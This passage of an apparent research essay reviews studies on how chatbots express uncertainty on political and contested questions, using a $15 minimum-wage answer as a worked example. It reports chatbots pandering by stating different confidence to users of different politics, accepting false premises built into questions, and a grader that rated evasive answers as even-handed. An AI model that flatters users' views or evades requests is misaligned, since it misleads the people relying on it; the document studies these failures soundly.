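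Moving towards a user's view is sometimes correct, since some users start out right. Stating different levels of confidence in the same fact to different users is harder to defend. Suppose a chatbot tells one user that it is 90% sure a vaccine is safe and tells another 60%. Whatever the evidence supports, at least one of these figures is off by 15 points or more. New evidence from a user could justify a difference, but a user's politics are not evidence about whether a vaccine is safe.

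The simulated users may have signaled their politics more clearly than real people do, which would exaggerate the effect. But if real conversations are even somewhat similar, pandering is especially misleading for people who judge an advisor by whether it agrees with them on questions they feel sure about. The chatbot's agreement would reflect their own opinion, and it would sound more confident about views they already favored.

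### Loaded questions

Users can also reveal what they believe by how they phrase a question. Someone who asks "Why did rent control fail in Boston?" assumes that it did. Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, tested three models on 882 German-language questions containing a false assumption about a party's policies. One was whether voters had discovered that Germany's Christian Democrats wanted to replace the euro with a national currency, which was not the party's policy.

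GPT-4o went along with the false assumption in 41% of its answers, rejected it in 38% and was unclear in the rest. The two smaller models rejected it less often, Llama 3 in 21% of answers and Mistral in 10%.

Lack of knowledge explains only part of this. The researchers also asked about each policy directly, three times in a form where the right answer was yes and three times where it was no. GPT-4o was right 90% of the time when the answer was yes but only 64% when it was no, which suggests a bias towards agreeing. Even when it answered all six direct questions correctly, it rejected the false assumption in all three attempts at the loaded question only 53% of the time.

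These models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. The test is still useful because an ordinary calibration audit would miss the problem. A model's stated confidence could match its accuracy on every direct question, yet the model could still fail to correct a false belief whenever a user built it into the question.

### When the evidence is missing, vague or contradictory

Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, tested the more recent models GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash. They asked the models where parties in the 2025 German and Dutch elections stood on policies. For each question, they started with a passage explaining the party's position. They then left it unchanged, removed it, made it vague, placed it among irrelevant passages, replaced it with an opposing party's position or added a passage that contradicted it.

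Three other models judged whether each answer was faithful to the evidence, impartial, and no more or less certain than the evidence justified. Peters and colleagues call this last quality epistemic calibration. Unlike ordinary calibration, it compares an answer's wording with the evidence supplied, not with the model's accuracy.

In the German tests, the models averaged 98% for impartiality and 85% for epistemic calibration, their weakest score. They scored 97% overall when the evidence was clear, 86% when it was missing, 85% when it was vague and 80% when it was contradictory. When the evidence was vague, they made its limits clear only 61% of the time. When it was contradictory, GPT-5.4 and Qwen often adopted whichever position came first, though this pattern did not recur in the Dutch tests.

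When the passage was missing, GPT-5.4 always abstained. Claude and Qwen usually said the evidence was missing, but often answered from memory anyway. Peters and colleagues count these answers as failures, although 93% of Claude's and 79% of Qwen's matched the party's real position. That seems too strict if the user can tell that the answer comes from memory, since an answer with a 93% chance of being right is more useful than none. Marking the models down is more justified in the vague and contradictory cases, where they often gave the user no warning.

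No human checked the judges' verdicts. The models answered each question separately, without a user whose views might sway them, so the scores measure how they handle poor evidence under favourable conditions.

### What auditors can test without a scoring key

An auditor can score a chatbot's calibration only after deciding which answers were right. This is easiest with forecasts. If a chatbot states probabilities for several hundred upcoming court rulings and ballot measures, the auditor can wait for the results and compute its Brier score.

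For disputed facts, the auditor has to choose an answer key, and people may dispute the choice. For rent control, the auditor could use Kholodilin's review. A chatbot calibrated against published research will share any widespread mistake in that research, but the research is still a meaningful standard because new studies can correct it.

Value questions have no answer key. Suppose a chatbot says it is 80% confident that the security of sitting tenants should count for more than the chances of people looking for a home. Nobody can collect a hundred statements like this and count how many are right. The Brier formula can't be applied either, because there is no outcome to subtract from the stated confidence. Even if there are moral truths, an auditor would face McGrath's problem of how to check the answers.

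A developer could use majority opinion, or the views of its own staff, as the answer key. The resulting figure would measure how well the model predicts what those people think. It can be useful if the chatbot presents it as a fact about opinion, but it misleads users who take "80%" as the chance that the answer is morally right.

Some tests work without any key. An auditor can put the same factual claim to a chatbot in conversations with different kinds of user, as *AI Pandering* does, and measure how far its confidence varies. If it gives two users the probabilities $q_1$ and $q_2$ for one claim, and neither user has supplied relevant evidence, then miscalibration adds at least

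$$\left(\frac{q_1-q_2}{2}\right)^2$$

to its average Brier penalty over the two conversations, whatever the right probability is. For 90% and 60%, this is 0.0225. The auditor can calculate it for a claim that nobody has settled.

The probabilities a chatbot gives for a claim and its opposite should add up to 100%. GPT-4o tended to agree when Lachenmaier and colleagues asked it direct questions, which suggests that some models would fail this test. Auditors can also change a detail that shouldn't matter. Peters and colleagues replaced party names with labels such as "Party A" and asked for answers in English instead of German or Dutch. Some of the differences in how the models treated parties shrank, which suggests that the models had been responding partly to the party's name.

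On value questions, an auditor has to decide which parts of a chatbot's advice should stay the same across users. A tenant who cares most about staying in her home and a friend who cares most about new building could reasonably get different advice about the same vote, but the facts and the list of people who stand to gain or lose should not differ. Requiring identical recommendations would penalize a chatbot for taking users' priorities into account, but the auditor still needs to detect pandering. One way is to have simulated users state the same priorities while giving different signs of their politics.

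A chatbot that gave everyone the same slanted account would pass a consistency test, so auditors can also check whether it reports disagreement accurately. What experts believe is a matter of fact, even when the question they disagree about is not. If a chatbot says that 95% of studies found higher rents in uncontrolled dwellings, the auditor can compare this with Kholodilin's figure of 14 out of 17 studies, or 82%, and record an error of 13 points. If it cites the 2012 poll to say that economists oppose the rent cap, the auditor can lower its score, because the poll's question was narrower.

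An auditor can check whether the chatbot describes each position as its supporters would. Peters and colleagues found that even models that otherwise scored close to full marks for impartiality tended to soften the parties' language. The amount of softening varied most for the far-right AfD and the left-wing Die Linke. When the researchers hid the party names, the AfD's score on this check improved the most. A voter who relied on these summaries might think the parties disagree less strongly than they do.

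## Experiments on how chatbots show uncertainty

A model's ability to identify its doubtful answers helps people only if the wording of its answers lets them identify the doubtful ones too. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much information about reliability is lost between the model and the reader. They recorded each model's internal confidence, which for multiple-choice questions was the probability it assigned to the answer it chose. Then they showed people the answer with the model's usual explanation and asked how likely the answer was to be right.

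In the first experiment, 122 Americans each judged 40 answers to exam questions or trivia from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o mini. The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. The participants' estimates scored about 0.6, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance.

Participants also thought the models were more accurate than they were. This may be partly because Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and the models got only 50–63% right. Someone used to a more accurate chatbot would overestimate these models even without misreading anything. But the choice of questions can't explain why people were so poor at telling the right answers from the wrong ones.

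A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the explanations. They began "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of the model's internal confidence. They also came in three lengths, from a bare statement of about nine words to a full explanation of around a hundred. People gave higher estimates when the wording was more confident and when the explanation was longer. The extra length didn't help them spot errors. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements.

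To estimate the effect of honest wording, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. These ratings were better calibrated than those in the first experiment and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. But this is a simulation, because participants saw mismatched wording about two thirds of the time and so had no reason to trust the chatbot's hedges.

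Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved participants' estimates but did not make their own answers more accurate. On the exam questions, participants saw the model's answer before giving their own, and they went along with it 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions. A warning that an answer is doubtful is useful to people who know more than the model or can check elsewhere, and these participants mostly had neither advantage.

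In the other study that started this line of research, *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had people answer medical questions with help from an AI that sometimes hedged. The hedges made people less confident in the AI and less likely to accept its answers. Later papers disagree about whether this helped. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, say that "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on the AI when it was wrong, and that an impersonal version ("there is uncertainty, but...") worked less well. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, cite the same experiment as evidence that hedging lowers acceptance without improving accuracy.

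The disagreement is about what a hedge is for. If a hedge makes people reject right and wrong answers equally often, it lowers reliance in general, which helps only if people were relying on the chatbot too much. A hedge that lowers reliance mainly when the chatbot is wrong helps even if they weren't.

### Hedging on facts and on opinions

Most experiments on hedging use questions with a known answer. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) also used opinions. Its 304 American participants each judged 12 factual claims and 12 opinions, in mixed order. The opinions came from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post controversial views for others to dispute.

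Participants used a slider to rate factual claims and opinions from 0 (certainly false, or completely disagree) to 100 (certainly true, or completely agree). They couldn't choose 50, so everyone had to take a side. They then read a response from an AI and set the slider again. The AI was always right about the factual claims, though participants didn't know this. For opinions, it supported the participant's side half the time and opposed it half the time.

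Wu and colleagues wrote each response in three tones. The low-confidence version hedged, with phrases such as "I'm not sure". The high-confidence version used words such as "undoubtedly", and the medium-confidence version did neither. The responses also varied in how much detail they gave. Some gave one fact and one source, and others gave at least two of each and some statistics.

| | Average shift towards the AI (points out of 100) |
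|---|---|
| Low confidence (hedged) | 10.6 |
| Medium confidence (neutral wording) | 15.6 |
| High confidence (emphatic wording) | 13.2 |
| Factual claims | 15.4 |
| Opinions | 10.9 |

Hedging reduced the AI's influence by about a third compared with neutral wording. Unconfident human advisors in Sah and colleagues' experiment lost about the same proportion of their influence when nobody could check them.

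People shifted their views slightly less after "undoubtedly" than after a plain statement, but this difference is uncertain because Wu and colleagues tested each only against the hedged version. Compared with hedged wording, plain wording also made people change sides more often, while emphatic wording had no clear effect. This may be because people already hear a plain statement as confident. If so, whether a chatbot hedges at all matters most, and this was also the most informative feature of models' wording in Liu and Cohan's audit.

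More detail made people shift their views further and change sides more often. This was good on the factual claims, because the AI was right. But the experiment can't show whether people would have resisted a false answer that came with two sources and some statistics.

The table understates the difference between facts and opinions. The AI agreed with the participant's first answer on 63% of the factual claims and only 50% of the opinions, and people have less room to move towards an AI that already agrees with them. The difference is 6.6 points instead of 4.5 in Wu and colleagues' statistical model, which adjusts for perceived agreement and for how strongly people felt at the start. A smaller bias overstates the difference. Wu and colleagues excluded ten people who got fewer than half of the factual claims right, and since the AI was always right, these people probably seldom followed it.

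Some of the apparent resistance to the AI was misunderstanding. In 19% of cases, people moved away from the position the AI had taken. But participants also reported which side they thought the AI was on, and about 10% of these reports were wrong. Only 12% of moves were away from the side participants thought the AI had taken.

Since the AI made no factual errors, the experiment can't show whether hedges help people reject wrong answers. Where hedges reduced the AI's influence on factual claims, they made people less likely to accept correct answers.

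### Hedges in the right and wrong places

Poelitz and colleagues tested hedging by an AI that was often wrong. In their puzzle task, a human helper sees a target pattern made of four pieces, while an AI worker sees 24 available pieces but not the pattern. The helper describes a piece, and the AI places one and reports back. If the helper asks for "the pink spiral piece" and there are two, the AI may well place the wrong one.

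In the experiment, 210 British adults read recorded exchanges from the helper's point of view and said what they would do next, such as accepting the placement or asking the AI to check it. The AI, GPT-4.1, had chosen the right piece 36% of the time. Each participant saw one of five versions.

| What participants saw | Accepted right placements | Accepted wrong placements |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
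| The message plus a description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| The same, with hedges only on errors | 74% | 36% |
| The same, with hedges where the model was unsure | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

With only the original message, people couldn't tell right placements from wrong ones. When the message also described the piece precisely, people could compare the description with what they had asked for. This cut wrong acceptances by over a quarter, had almost no downside, and didn't require the model to estimate its own reliability.

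The hedges in the third row would be impossible in practice, because Poelitz and colleagues used the answer key to put them on about half of the wrong placements and none of the right ones. Acceptance of the hedged wrong placements fell from 59% to 34%. Acceptance of right placements fell only from 79% to 74%, which could be due to chance.

For the fourth row, they used the same hedges but placed them according to the model's own uncertainty about which piece the helper meant. This put hedges on 29 wrong placements and 13 right ones. People accepted the hedged errors less often (41%, down from 57%), but their acceptance of the hedged right placements fell further, from 87% to 49%. They accepted errors without a hedge slightly more often (62%, up from 56%), perhaps because they took the missing hedge as reassurance. With so few placements, all of these changes are uncertain.

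The model did little better than chance at hedging the placements it got wrong. It was wrong on 69% of the placements it hedged, compared with 64% of all placements.

In a batch of 100 placements, 36 right and 64 wrong, the perfectly placed hedges would prevent about 13 wrong acceptances and lose about two right ones, compared with descriptions alone. On the same comparison, the model's own hedges would prevent about four wrong acceptances and lose about seven right ones. If the model's own hedges changed acceptance rates by the same amounts for a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, they would prevent less than one wrong acceptance per 100 answers and lose about 17 right ones.

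This is evidence only against badly placed hedges. GPT-4.1's uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.5 on the placements in this experiment, which means it separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Some models do much better on other tasks, as Claude Sonnet 4 did on trivia once Tao and colleagues told it to hedge. A developer should check how well a model's hedges separate right answers from wrong ones before encouraging it to hedge more. Participants also judged recordings, so the experiment doesn't show how they would behave in a live exchange, where they could learn how reliable the hedges were.

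### Confidence labels and percentages

An interface can also display a model's confidence separately from its answer. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues tested verbal confidence labels in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*. In their experiment, 184 people tried to solve 20 logic puzzles and then saw scripted advice, presented as coming from an AI, that was right half the time. A label described the system as highly, moderately or slightly confident.

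When labels showed high confidence on right advice or low confidence on wrong advice, participants' accuracy on the puzzles rose by 20 percentage points after the advice. When the labels were misleading, accuracy rose by only 2 points.

Fregosi and colleagues call their labels calibrated and miscalibrated, but the two kinds differed just as much in discrimination, or how well they separated right advice from wrong. Each participant saw a mix of both kinds. Eight labels correctly indicated whether the advice was right, seven indicated the opposite, and five were moderate. Together the labels were almost useless, but people still followed them. When the labels were misleading, the index for abandoning a right answer after wrong advice was about three times as high (0.46 against 0.14), and the index for sticking to a wrong answer despite right advice was more than eleven times as high (6.29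 against 0.54).

Every participant saw labels with the advice, so the experiment can't show how much better good labels are than no labels. The two kinds of label also appeared on different puzzles in a fixed order, and differences in the puzzles' difficulty may explain part of the gap.

Participants rated advice with a high-confidence label as more useful than advice with a low-confidence one (2.48 against 1.87 on a four-point scale). The label's accuracy made much less difference (2.21 for accurate labels against 2.09 for inaccurate ones). A developer who chose labels by asking users how useful they were would therefore tend to choose overconfident ones.

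One argument for deliberately overstating an AI's confidence is that doing so sometimes improved users' accuracy in work by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), which Fregosi and colleagues cite. This could happen when people give good advice too little weight and the exaggeration makes up for it. But the right amount of exaggeration would differ from user to user.

People interpret percentages in different ways, even though percentages look more precise than labels. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users. Some took a percentage as the probability that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One assumed that high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between interpretations during their interview.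 Most still preferred percentages to words.

Warren and colleagues then showed 5,151 Americans a screenshot of one chatbot answer about caring for a snake plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Half the answers were wrong, and the wrong dose was five times too high. Each screenshot had a confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), sources, sources combined with confident or cautious wording, or no indicator.

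People who saw a high confidence indicator rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 on average, and those who saw a low one rated it at 3.62. Right answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong answers 3.62, so the indicator affected ratings about as much as correctness did, even though it was unrelated to whether the answer was right.

Both effects are small, and ratings with an indicator often did not differ from ratings without one. Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer mattered. Trust rose by about half a point for right answers and fell by 1.4 points for wrong ones. High-confidence indicators led to larger losses of trust than low-confidence ones, much as errors hurt confident witnesses more than unsure ones in Tenney and colleagues' studies. Warren and colleagues measured only impressions, so their results don't show whether the indicators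 would have changed how anyone watered the plant.

### One figure, or one for every word

A long answer can be reliable in some sentences and unreliable in others, and a single percentage doesn't show which. Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether showing uncertainty in more detail helps. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw no information about uncertainty, a second saw one figure for the whole answer, a third saw a diagram with a figure for each step of the reasoning, and a fourth saw shading on each word with high uncertainty. Everyone could follow links or search the web before answering.

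None of the displays made people more accurate. All four groups got between 62% and 66% right, and the differences could be due to chance.

Shading the words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. The increase was about 6 points both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, so a display of doubt made people rely on the AI more without making them more selective. Part of the problem may be that a word's probability depends on phrasing as well as facts. A model can split probability between "physician" and "doctor" while giving the diagnosis itself a high probability.

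Both the step-by-step diagram and the single figure lowered people's confidence in their own answers. The diagram also made them less likely to follow links or search the web. They seem to have treated it as a substitute for checking, which is risky when the figures come from the same model as the answer. The three displays used different graphics and different ways of estimating uncertainty, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of detail.

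Marking specific parts of an answer as uncertain can help when the user can act on them. Warren and colleagues cite a study in which highlighting the code that programmers would probably need to edit helped them finish faster. In another study they cite, highlighting uncertain parts of a model's output reduced over-reliance but also made people reject more correct answers.

### Sources and web search

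Sources let people check an answer instead of taking the chatbot's word for how reliable it is. Warren and colleagues' interviewees wanted sources, and many felt that a confidence rating was not enough without them. In a survey of 1,000 American chatbot users, Warren and colleagues also found that people checked answers mainly by searching online or looking at the sources provided. One of the least common methods was asking the chatbot how confident it was.

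But sources can reassure people who never open them. According to Warren and colleagues, a later experiment by Kim and colleagues found that sources made people more confident in their answers, and that those who checked the sources were better at judging when to rely on the AI. Over-reliance fell but did not disappear. Interviewees said they might skip checking when in a hurry, and some had followed links to pages that did not exist.

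Letting people search the web has had similar results. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, point out that participants in Kim and colleagues' 2024 experiment could search the web. Searching reduced blind agreement with the AI and improved accuracy, but people with the AI still did worse overall than people without it, partly because having an AI answer made them check less.

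Yazan and colleagues gave 199 people six hard questions, such as which non-primate animals first recognised themselves in a mirror. A chatbot answered three correctly and gave plausible wrong answers to the other three. For the mirror question, the right answer was bottlenose dolphins and the wrong one was Asian elephants. A search button sat beneath the chatbot, and a browser extension recorded which pages people visited.

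Everyone in the experiment could use search, but people still over-relied on wrong answers, and some under-relied on right ones. Whether they checked depended more on what they already thought of chatbots than on the particular answer. Some checked every time and others never did. Because there was no comparison group without search, the experiment doesn't show how much search helped.

Consulting another AI predicted higher accuracy, while ordinary web search did not. This is a correlation, and people who consult a second AI may be more careful in other ways. Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments in which searching online for more information about false or misleading news made people 18–22% more likely to believe it.

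Yazan and colleagues gave half their participants a warm chatbot, which opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis, and the other half a neutral one. Both versions gave the same facts, but participants agreed with the warm chatbot's wrong answers more often. A plainer tone might therefore reduce over-reliance without removing information. Unlike hedging, it doesn't depend on the model's ability to detect its own errors.

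### Answering first, and refusing to answer

Some designs try to make people think before they see the AI's advice, for example by asking for their own answer first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) reported in *To Trust or to Think* that forcing people to think can reduce over-reliance.

People who answer before seeing a chatbot's advice will probably under-rely on it more. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel's participants used other people's opinions better when they had not been able to form an estimate of their own. Fregosi and colleagues had everyone answer first, and their participants often kept wrong answers when right advice came with a low-confidence label. But the study had no group that saw the advice straight away, so it can't show what answering first contributed. Answering first probably suits people who know something about the subject and have a chatbot that is often wrong much better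 than it suits novices with a good chatbot.

Refusing to answer prevents errors but also withholds the right answers the chatbot would have given. In Peters and colleagues' tests, it would have withheld many, because Claude was usually right about parties' positions even when answering from memory. Refusal makes more sense when the model is usually wrong or when a mistake would do serious harm.

A chatbot can also ask for clarification, which requires only another message from the user. Poelitz and colleagues replayed the puzzle instructions to three models and found that they seldom asked. GPT-4.1 did so on 3.5% of turns, GPT-5.5 on 6.2% and GPT-5 on 16.7%. GPT-5's questions were fairly well placed, since it asked on 22% of the turns where the original AI had chosen the wrong piece and on 11% of those where it had chosen the right one. This difference nearly vanished when GPT-5 saw the puzzle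 as text instead of pictures.

None of these experiments tracked what people did after a chatbot refused. Some users might settle for whatever help the chatbot still offers, as Adam Johnson did with his ballot. Others might turn to a less careful chatbot or go with their first instinct.

### How few of these studies are about politics

Hardly any of this evidence comes from political questions. The experiments used exam questions, trivia, logic puzzles, pictures of puzzle pieces, and questions about medicine, physics and a house plant. Steyvers and colleagues included trivia about politics, but those questions had settled answers. In Warren and colleagues' survey, people rated knowing when a chatbot is unsure as less important for voting information than for health, legal or financial questions.

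Only Wu and colleagues tested hedging on contested opinions, and their statements came from a general debating forum rather than from party politics. Their averages for hedged, neutral and emphatic wording also combine facts and opinions, and their statistical model doesn't test whether tone affected the two differently. So even this experiment doesn't show whether "I'm not sure" would make the tenant more careful about a chatbot's view of the rent cap, or just less interested in it.

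## What a chatbot should say on a contested question

Researchers don't seem to have tested a complete format for answering political questions, so any proposal has to draw on experiments with puzzles, trivia and medical advice. A specific example makes it easier to judge which findings apply. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether the United States should raise its federal minimum wage to $15 an hour.

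### Three answers about a $15 minimum wage

In *The Effects on Employment and Family Income of Increasing the Federal Minimum Wage* (2019), the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares nonpartisan estimates for the US Congress, forecast the effects of raising the minimum from $7.25 to $15 an hour by 2025. It expected 17 million workers to get a raise, 1.3 million others to lose their jobs, and the number of people in poverty to fall by 1.3 million. But it gave a two-thirds chance that job losses would be anywhere between about zero and 3.7 million.

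*Own-Wage Elasticity* (Dube and Zipperer, 2024) reviewed 72 published studies of minimum wage increases. In the median study, job losses cancelled out only about 13% of the extra earnings that low-paid workers stood to gain. *Myth or Measurement* (Neumark and Shirley, 2022) found that nearly four in five estimates from American research pointed to fewer jobs. Both findings can be right, because most estimates can show job losses while the losses are small. So a chatbot could tell one user that most studies find job losses and another that the losses are usually modest, and each would get an accurate but slanted summary.

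A confident answer might read:

> Yes. A $15 minimum wage would give 17 million workers a raise and lift 1.3 million people out of poverty. Research shows that minimum wages cause very few job losses.

The figures come from respectable sources, but the answer omits the CBO's forecast of job losses and presents a policy judgment as if it were a research finding. A chatbot could use the same CBO report to answer "No, it would destroy 1.3 million jobs" with equal confidence. A reader who already agrees with either answer could quote it as proof that the experts are on their side, and a reader with no opinion might adopt whichever answer they see.

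A uniformly hedged answer might read:

> It's hard to say. A $15 minimum wage might help some workers, but it could possibly lead to job losses. Some economists support it and others oppose it, so the overall effect is uncertain.

Nothing in the answer is false, but it makes the raises sound as uncertain as the job losses, even though many people would almost certainly be paid more. Readers can conclude that nobody really knows and keep whatever view they had.

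This style is close to what OpenAI (2025) recommends in its Model Spec, a document that sets out how its models should behave. The October 27, 2025 version includes a sample answer on whether to raise taxes on the wealthy. The answer explains that higher taxes can pay for public services and "could discourage investment", but it gives no figures and doesn't indicate how likely or large these effects are.

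An answer split by kind of claim might read:

> I'm fairly confident that past increases in the minimum wage mostly raised low-paid workers' total earnings. Economists still disagree about how many jobs the increases eliminated, partly because they disagree about which states make a fair comparison. I'm much less sure what a $15 federal minimum would do, because few past increases were that large. In 2019 the Congressional Budget Office forecast that it would eliminate 1.3 million jobs by 2025, with a two-thirds chance that the figure would be between about zero and 3.7 million. It also expected 17 million people to get a raise. Pay has gone up since then, so these numbers would probably be smaller today. More research can't settle whether the raises are worth the risk to other people's jobs, because that depends on how much each matters to you.

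The last paragraph lets the user work out whether the uncertainty about job losses matters to them. At the CBO's central estimate, 13 people get a raise for each person who loses a job. If 3.7 million people lose their jobs, fewer than five get a raise for each job lost. Someone who would accept one lost job for every three raises can support the policy anywhere in that range. For someone who wants at least ten raises per lost job, the decision depends on whether the loss is above or below 1.7 million, and the forecast isn't precise enough to show which. This comparison is crude because it ignores the size of the raises and how long people stay out of work.

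Readers can misuse this answer too. A supporter can quote only the low end of the CBO's range, no jobs lost, and an opponent only the high end, 3.7 million. Either may treat these figures as limits, although the CBO gave a one-in-three chance that the result would fall outside them. Someone in a hurry may read only the first paragraph. The answer is also much longer than the others, and Steyvers and colleagues found that people trust longer explanations more without getting better at spotting errors.

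### The evidence for each part

The case for separating facts, forecasts and values in an answer rests mostly on logic. Separating them makes the answer less likely to present a finding about jobs as a verdict on the policy. In the nearest political evidence, Wu and colleagues' participants changed their minds less on opinions than on factual claims, but nobody had labelled the claims for them, so this doesn't show that labels help. In Villavicencio and colleagues' medical experiment, people who saw a step-by-step diagram checked less, and splitting an answer into parts might have the same effect. It still seems worth doing, since the main drawback is a longer answer.

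More evidence supports giving each factual claim its own confidence level, though all of it comes from other tasks. In Poelitz and colleagues' puzzle experiment, hedges on wrong placements helped people reject those placements, but only when the researchers used the answer key to decide where the hedges went. Warren and colleagues' interviewees asked for something similar. One suggested that a chatbot put its less certain sentences in bold and ask users to check them. Marking claims this way would help only if the model is noticeably less accurate on the claims it marks. A developer can test that on factual questions with known answers, though a model that does well on trivia may do worse on economics.

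Ulmer and colleagues report that people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. People also take such words to mean a higher chance when the event is common or its consequences are severe. "Possible job losses" may therefore sound likelier than "possible price rises", even if the chatbot considers them equally likely. Numbers avoid this problem but can sound more precise than the estimate behind them. A reasonable compromise is to quote a number where a named forecaster has published one, as the CBO did, and otherwise to pair words with a rough figure, such as "probably, perhaps two chances in three".

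### Where the doubt comes from

Users can respond to doubt more sensibly if they know its cause. If the evidence is thin, they can look for more or wait. If experts disagree, users can find out why, and whether the dissenters have a good argument. If the disagreement is about values, reading more studies won't resolve it, and users have to decide what matters to them.

The political evidence here concerns models rather than users. The models Peters and colleagues audited often failed to flag contradictory evidence. For two newer parties, Germany's BSW and the Dutch BBB, they typically merged conflicting passages into a single position, which would have given a voter no sign that anything was in doubt. Irrelevant passages hardly affected the answers, so the models seem able to find the right evidence but not always to detect when it is inconclusive.

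Warren and colleagues asked participants whether they had enough information to judge answers about house plants, physics and medicine. Ratings were highest, at 3.50 out of 5, when an answer came with both sources and wording that reflected confidence, such as a remark that experts agree. Answers with a prominent confidence label scored 3.34. The difference is small, and the ratings measure whether people felt well informed, which they can do while believing a wrong answer. The proposal is promising for political questions but has not been tested on them.

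### Treating users alike and showing a record

A chatbot should express the same confidence whatever the user's politics. This recommendation has the most direct support from research on political questions, because the audit in *AI Pandering* found that ChatGPT's and Grok's confidence varied with the user's politics. A developer could guard against this by having the model draft the factual part of its answer from a neutral rewording of the question, before it considers the user's remarks. The chatbot could still adapt its tone to the user, and should still revise its answer if the user supplies evidence.

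Showing the chatbot's past accuracy by topic is difficult, and the evidence on whether it helps is mixed and comes from non-political tasks. In research by Jones and colleagues, feedback helped participants discount an inaccurate assistant. But in one of Gaertig and Simmons's baseball studies, seeing a good forecaster's record made people less willing to follow its forecasts.

Political topics also have too few questions that can be scored. Suppose a chatbot has answered 50 questions on a topic and got 80% right. With a margin of error of about 11 points, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 91%. Narrowing that margin to 4 points takes about 400 questions. There will never be 400 settled forecasts about minimum wages, so a developer would have to pool them with other economic questions, and the pooled score would be a weaker measure of the chatbot's accuracy on minimum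 wages. Developers also replace their models often, and each new model starts without a record.

Showing a chatbot's accuracy record makes most sense for forecasts with definite outcomes, such as court rulings and ballot measures. The record should appear next to a benchmark, because 80% accuracy is unimpressive if ordinary polls reach 85%. The chatbot should also make clear that its record doesn't cover value questions.

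Asking for the user's own view first is the weakest of the proposals. Forming an opinion first can make people use advice worse, as in Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel's calorie experiment, and stating it gives the chatbot something to agree with. The chatbot should ask about the user's priorities instead of their conclusion, because it can't help someone weigh pay raises against lost jobs without knowing how much they care about each. Users who want to compare the answer with their own first guess can write the guess down outside the chat. The experiments behind this advice used calorie estimates and other non-political tasks, and the effect on political reasoning could be different.

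### False balance and dodging

This caution may make settled facts look open. Warren and colleagues' experiment includes an unintended example. In one version, the chatbot used Newton's second law correctly but added that there might be "disagreement in the math world" about the approach, when there is none. If experts agree, attributing doubt to expert disagreement is worse than a vague hedge.

False balance does more harm when many people already believe the poorly supported side. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's initial pool of 2,414 Americans, 93% held at least one of six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject. A chatbot that gave each side of those questions a paragraph would probably leave many of these beliefs in place. It would do better to give its confidence in each claim separately, so that it can state well-supported claims plainly and hedge only the rest.

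It remains unclear who decides which claims are well supported. OpenAI tells its models to give views attention in proportion to "their level of acceptance and evidential support", but these can conflict. The belief that "Buy American" policies make the country richer is popular but has little support among economists. On a factual claim, evidence should take priority, and the chatbot can report the claim's popularity separately. On a value question, popularity helps to decide which views to describe, though it doesn't make any of them right.

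Expressing uncertainty can also be a way to avoid answering. Ulmer and colleagues describe how people hedge to be polite and to avoid blame if they turn out to be wrong. A company with customers in both parties has similar motives. A useful test is whether a hedge identifies something the user could check or think about. "Few past increases were that large" does, but "it depends on many factors" doesn't.

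Automated grading may fail to distinguish even-handed answers from evasive ones. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check in which OpenAI's GPT-5 graded a sample of 250 prompts that Claude models had also graded. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of responses as even-handed even though one of them appeared helpful and neutral but did not engage with the request. A developer who trained a model on such grades could teach it to evade requests.

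### Trust and neutrality

Honest signals of reliability can themselves persuade people. One of Warren and colleagues' interviewees said that a link made it seem as if the chatbot "went in and did research". A split answer with ranges and caveats might have the same effect, and a persuader could easily copy the format. Warren and colleagues suggest that chatbots err on the side of low confidence, because people lost more trust after a confident error than after a cautious one. In politics, users may never lose that trust, because they seldom discover the error. Independent audits would have to make up for the missing feedback by checking whether claims stated with high confidence are right more often. Even if a chatbot's factual claims did well in an audit, that would be no reason to defer to it on values.

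The political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. A small change to the prompt made many models' answers more neutral, and more users trusted those answers. Hall suggests that companies measure users' perceptions of slant and adjust their models accordingly.

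That would be useful for catching loaded language, but perceptions are a poor measure of accuracy. A model could gain trust by softening true claims that one party dislikes. Perceptions can also change even if the model stays the same, as they did after DiGiuseppe and Robison's warnings.

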